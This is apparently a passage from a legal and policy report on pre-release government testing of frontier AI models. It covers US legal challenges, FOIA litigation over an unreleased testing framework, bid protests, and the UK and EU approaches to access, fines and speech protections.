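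The Supreme Court applied this rule to a national security case in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued because the government had put him on the No Fly List. Officials later removed him and declared that they would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The Court unanimously held that the case could continue because the declaration did not rule out putting Fikre back on the list if he did the same kinds of things again.

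Legion could have made much the same argument. Withdrawing the controls on two models did not prevent the Commerce Department from imposing controls on their successors, and Kessler's July testimony suggested that it might do so. Legion also planned to keep building on new frontier models, so another order could easily affect it.

The government's best answer would have been that the directive responded to one reported flaw in particular models. Fikre was also on the list himself, while Legion was one of many customers. A later order might concern a company whose models Legion did not use. A judge might also have hesitated to rule on a hypothetical directive with different facts and perhaps a different legal basis.

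A related exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged conduct must end too quickly for courts to review it fully, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. Eighteen days easily meets the first requirement. The second would have raised the same doubts about whether the next order would affect Legion.

Legion had a reasonable chance of avoiding dismissal for mootness, especially after Kessler's testimony. But it would still have had to argue the difficult claim that the department had exceeded its powers, and pay for that litigation after getting back what it wanted.

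Legion could not easily have kept the case going by asking for money. The APA lets people seek orders against the government, not damages. A claim that the government had taken Legion's contractual right without compensation would have had to overcome *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's output, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, so it owed the customer nothing.

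### Protect Democracy's suit for the framework

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) avoids many of these obstacles. Anyone may ask an agency for records and sue if it fails to provide them, even if they have not lost access to a model and do not intend to release one. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on threats to democratic government, used the act to seek the text of the framework. The group's *Complaint* (2026) explains that the text matters to everyone else's claims because "[c]ourts cannot review action they cannot identify."

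On August 7, the group sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau. It asked for the framework, the participants' names, the criteria for early access and the government's legal basis, but not for the classified benchmark. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July under another part of the June order.

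It wanted the agencies to move its requests ahead of others. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the export bureau did not answer within the 10 days the law allows for such a decision, and the science office asked the group to send its request another way. (Rothrock, who had filed his own requests in June, waited 58 days for the first agency to refuse him faster treatment.)

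Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and produce what they could by September 30. It argued that the information would soon be out of date because developers kept releasing new models under rules that outsiders could not read. The parties then reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request to four categories.

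The agreement did not produce the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms that ONCD sent a letter refusing to release the key documents. The letter, dated October 30, came with an index that described each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. Agencies had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and refused to release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the breakdown:

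| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government may be able to use Exemption 1, the national security exemption, even though the official's August remark suggested the framework was unclassified. The 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify a document after someone asks for it, if the government has not already released it to the public and a senior official takes part personally. ONCD wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Judges usually defer to such predictions, but they might be less willing to here because the government had already shown the text to several companies.

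Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects details of cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. The act seems unlikely to cover the whole text of a framework that the government wrote itself. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information and seems a better fit for the 28 messages, since officials took the partners' names from private customer lists.

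The government's use of Exemption 5 to withhold the framework also looks vulnerable. This exemption protects internal discussions, including advice to the president and advice from government lawyers. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished advice given before a decision from the policy an agency finally adopts, which the public is generally entitled to see. Sharing a document with outside companies also weakens the claim that it is internal. Executive privilege can protect some records held by agencies, so Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, went too far when he argued in August that the agencies had no such privilege. But the privilege is a poor fit for a document that tells developers how a program works.

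The judge can read withheld records in private, which would take little time for a seven-page framework. As of early December, the court did not appear to have published a ruling on the exemptions. If Protect Democracy wins, the public might learn whether a developer may release a model when the review period ends, but the court would not have to decide whether the government could lawfully block the release.

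### What the index shows about legal authority

Protect Democracy asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The government pointed to only one record, the May 24 draft order, which includes ONCD's discussion of authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel. Officials were therefore discussing the legal basis nine days before President Trump signed the final order.

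The index does not name any statute or show what the lawyers concluded. They could have found a strong legal basis, or warned that the program had to stay voluntary because there was none. The draft also predates the framework by more than two months, so it cannot contain legal advice on the finished text.

The index covers only the four agencies that Protect Democracy sued, so the government may have other legal analysis. Lawyers at the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, which are not defendants, may have written opinions that this search would not have found.

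A missing statute also matters less while the program stays voluntary. The index would be useful to a developer resisting compulsion mainly as a lead, because the developer's lawyers could ask the government to identify the authority discussed in May.

### What a bid protest can reach

Federal contracting offers another route into court. A company that thinks an agency has run a competition unlawfully can file a bid protest with the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims, challenging the terms of the solicitation or how officials chose the winner. Bloomberg Government's *ASRC Abandons Protest of $76 Million Homeland Security Award* (April 2026) described a protest in which a losing bidder argued that the winner had received an improper "high confidence" rating for experience and past performance.

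In the invented example, Birch lost a veterans' hospital contract because its rival had earned credit for government testing. Birch could argue that the credit restricted competition more than the department needed. It would have to do so before the deadline for offers, because bidders cannot normally wait until after the award to object to a published term. After the award, it could still argue that evaluators had given credit for something the solicitation did not mention, or had applied the stated criteria unfairly.

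Birch would also have to show that the error could have changed the result. That would be easy in the example, because removing five points for testing would have made Birch the winner. If Birch won the protest, the department might have to score the offers again or rewrite the solicitation. Neither GAO nor the court could use the case to abolish the framework or stop the NSA from testing other companies' models.

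Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract can file a protest. In *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025), an AI company objected that an intelligence agency had not properly considered its commercial software for part of a larger project. The full Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, held that the company could not protest because it had not bid on the main contract and could not have done so. The ruling would probably also bar a protest by an AI lab that sells to the government only through a consulting firm or reseller. The consulting firm or reseller could protest a testing condition, but it might find it cheaper to switch to a model the government has already tested.

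Some defense purchases are even harder to challenge. The Pentagon often buys experimental technology through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most procurement rules. GAO will consider whether an agency was allowed to use such an agreement, but it generally will not review how the agency picked the winner. Courts have disagreed about which of these disputes they can hear. A lab that lost an agreement because it refused a test might first have to argue over which court, if any, could hear its case.

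## How the United Kingdom and the European Union handle the same question

The United Kingdom tests frontier models before release, but no law requires developers to cooperate. The European Union (EU) can fine a developer that refuses to let officials examine its model, though it does not require a government test before release. Developers do not need permission to launch a model in either place.

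### Britain's agreements with developers

The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, gets early access to models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters in August 2026 that the institute had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, several times CAISI's operating budget. It has more than 100 technical staff, so developers get expert testing in return for access.

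In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to demand access to a model and to halt its deployment.

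Ministers could not fill those gaps by issuing an order. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), the court ruled against the king's messengers who had searched a writer's house and taken his papers on a minister's warrant, because no law authorized the search. British officials still need legal authority to enter a company's premises or take its property, so the institute can ask for a model but cannot compel a developer to hand it over.

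The institute examines models before release but does not approve them, and a developer may launch a model whatever the institute finds. Some press coverage in spring 2026, including a New York Times report on White House plans to vet new models, wrongly described Britain as having or developing a similar system of approval before release.

### When the institute lost access

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some people in Britain feared only Washington would get to review frontier models.

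On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report. The White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

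The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on September 22. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month, although neither company confirmed it. The administration had dropped its request by October 11. Access then seems to have resumed for at least one model, since OpenAI's November safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes findings from the institute.

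These events may reveal more about the American program than about the British one. A senior US official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with voluntary review, unless the official meant only that American testers should go before British ones.

A British testing law might not have covered Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organizations, so it would have fallen outside a law that applied to models on sale in Britain.

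### The debate over a British law

By early December 2026, the British government had not proposed a law requiring pre-release testing. In August, Narayan said the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped being enough to protect the public. In his October 12 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but announced no testing law in the published opening part of his safety argument.

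 He argued that no single country could deal with AI's risks, and pointed to Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

Others want a law sooner. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called in July for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). On December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, proposed giving independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared this to safety assessment in aviation and drug development, where companies need official approval to sell a new product, a stricter requirement than the access she proposed.

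Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory testing the next day. He argued that American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, and that a British law could leave the country without the technology it needs to defend itself (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

The government has proposed a narrower power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on October 19. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. The power would not require every model to be tested before launch,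 but ministers might be able to use it for testing if the final wording is as broad as Smith says. They would first have to consult the industry and write more detailed rules.

Britain's experience is modest evidence that voluntary testing does not inevitably become compulsory. The program has stayed voluntary for three years, and the government did not propose mandatory testing even after the institute lost access in September. But the loss of access strengthened the case for a law, and three years is a short time. FedRAMP, the American review program for cloud services, ran for 11 years before Congress wrote it into law.

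### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, put legal duties on developers from the start, rather than making voluntary government tests compulsory later. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

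Under Article 55, the developer must then:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The developer runs these tests itself or hires someone to run them. It does not have to send the model to the government or wait for an official to approve the results.

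These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the European market before the 2025 date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. In 2026, the EU amended the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring software, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The package did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

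### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission's *Article 92* gives the text as of July 27, 2026, after the Omnibus, and marks no changes to this power.

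If, for example, the scientists warn that a model already on sale in Europe can attack power grids, the AI Office consults a board of representatives from the member countries and may first discuss the developer's own tests with the company. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, through an online connection or other technical means. The request must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

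If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93, it can also require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer may instead offer commitments to fix the problem, which the Commission can make binding.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. Article 101 of the act, as adopted, sets the same maximum for refusing to provide information, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum for both refusals as 1 percent.

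It is too early to know how readily the Commission will use these powers. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining similar powers over them, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He also considers the AI Office badly understaffed. By early December 2026, the office did not appear to have publicly ordered any developer to withdraw a frontier model.

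The EU can compel testing, but mainly of models that people can already use. Its powers apply to developers that put models on the European market, so a company that offers a new model only to American partners before launch would largely avoid them.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

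A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release. It may finish the report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim version. It must also have qualified outside evaluators, who can be private, test the model unless an exception applies, such as when the model is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

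A developer that signs the code can use it to show compliance with the act, and the Commission must take the developer's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. The Commission has also said it will place more trust in companies that sign. But signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the Commission can still investigate.

A developer that rejects the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission expects it to compare its own measures with those in the code and explain how they meet the legal requirements. According to Christoph, such a developer can also expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Meta could therefore reject the code, but it still had to meet the legal requirements. Under the American framework, by contrast, a developer may decline the test itself.

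The code also offers some evidence against Reynolds's warning. Several leading American developers signed it and kept selling in Europe, even though the law behind it is binding. But Britain has a much smaller market, so companies might be quicker to leave it, and the EU had been able to impose fines for only four months when Reynolds spoke.

### How the three systems compare

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
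|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order and voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | AI Act |
| Cost of refusal | No set penalty, but a risk of export controls or lost sales | No legal penalty | Fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Published criteria | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework | No pass mark for release | Duties and computing threshold in the act, with details in the code |
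| Right of appeal | No appeal procedure in the June order | No decision on release to appeal | Review by EU courts |

The maximum penalty is clearest in the European Union, where a developer can calculate it in advance. In the United States, the consequences depend on what officials decide.

European criteria are more public but not always precise. Anyone can read the computing threshold and the list of duties, but the act does not set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell. The British committee found that the British government has also not defined which risks are acceptable.

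The EU gives developers the strongest right of appeal. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's General Court, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A company can also challenge an order to withdraw a model, but the order stays in force during the case unless the company asks the court to suspend it and the court agrees.

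### Protections for speech

Britain and the EU protect expression mainly by requiring the government to show that a restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate, meaning it goes no further than necessary. Neither has a rule against prior restraint like the American one.

In Britain, this test comes from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 made part of domestic law. Article 10 expressly allows countries to license broadcasters and cinemas. The European Court of Human Rights does not forbid restraints imposed before publication, but it examines them with particular care.

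In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights reviewed British court orders that stopped two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former intelligence officer. The court accepted the orders while the material was still secret, but found that keeping them in place after the book came out in the United States violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. By the same reasoning, a government would have more trouble defending an order against an open-weight model after people around the world had downloaded it.

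A developer might also find it easier to show that Article 10 applies than that releasing a model is speech under the First Amendment. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), an electronics company wanted to receive Soviet television by satellite to demonstrate its equipment at a trade fair. The court held that Article 10 covers the means of sending and receiving information as well as the content. A developer could argue that a model is such a means, though the government could still impose proportionate restrictions on it.

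British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament that violates rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. They can declare it incompatible with the convention, and Parliament then decides whether to change it. But if officials acted without legal authority, a developer could ask a court to overturn their decision.

EU courts can annul a Commission decision that violates the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. A developer could therefore challenge a disproportionate order to withdraw its model without proving that releasing the model was speech.
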